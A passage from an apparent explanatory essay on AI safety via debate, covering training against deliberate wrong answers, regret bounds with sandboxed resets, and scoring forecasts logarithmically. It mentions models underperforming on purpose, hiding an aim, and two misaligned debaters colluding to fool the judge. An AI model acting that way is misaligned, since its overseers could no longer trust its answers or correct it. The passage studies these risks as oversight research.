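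Kenton and colleagues ran a related but milder test by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But this did not test a model that deliberately protects a hidden aim, a harder case that they left for later work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start debate training before a system is misaligned enough to do that, so they also assume that training can start early enough.

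The third and fourth steps depend on how much damage a single decision can do. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from one decision, k the delay before retraining and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the system's total loss relative to an aligned system is at most proportional to ρk√T. Over a million decisions, √T is 1,000, so the average loss per decision is at most about ρk/1,000, ignoring the constant. This is reassuring if ρ is small, but it doesn't protect against a single decision that does irreversible harm. In the sketch, the research agent therefore runs in a sealed data centre, which developers reset after each run of, say, 12 hours.

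### Questions about the future

Some of the most important questions may not suit debate even if training works. Suppose a company asks whether releasing a new AI system would have good effects. The answer depends on how millions of people react, and perhaps nobody can work it out without simulating the world in detail. In the halving debate, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step because the computation has a definite result that they can find. They can't compute the effects of a release in the same way, so a dispute about those effects may never narrow to a step that the judge can check.

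The best reply is that debate only has to make the system report its best-supported forecast and the consequences it predicts, without proving that the forecast is correct. The debaters can then argue about probabilities, and the judge can check specific evidence, such as how often similar releases have caused harm.

Rewarding the debater whose forecast was closer to the outcome can favor exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano suggest instead scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. The exaggerated forecast then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, so on average it scores about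 0.09 lower.

But someone still has to supply the outcome. Developers can wait for the outcome of a forecast about next week, but the outcome of releasing a powerful system may come too late to use, so human judgement has to replace it. Good forecasters also rely on patterns they have learned from many past cases, and Barnes and Christiano expect debate to handle that kind of knowledge badly. The reply therefore works best for the parts of a forecast that rest on explicit reasoning, and much less well for the experience forecasters use to weigh those parts.

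The safety case sketch avoids the problem by restricting the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding those that involve value judgements. Whether to release the next system is outside this scope, because the answer depends on what counts as a good effect and a single mistake could do great harm.
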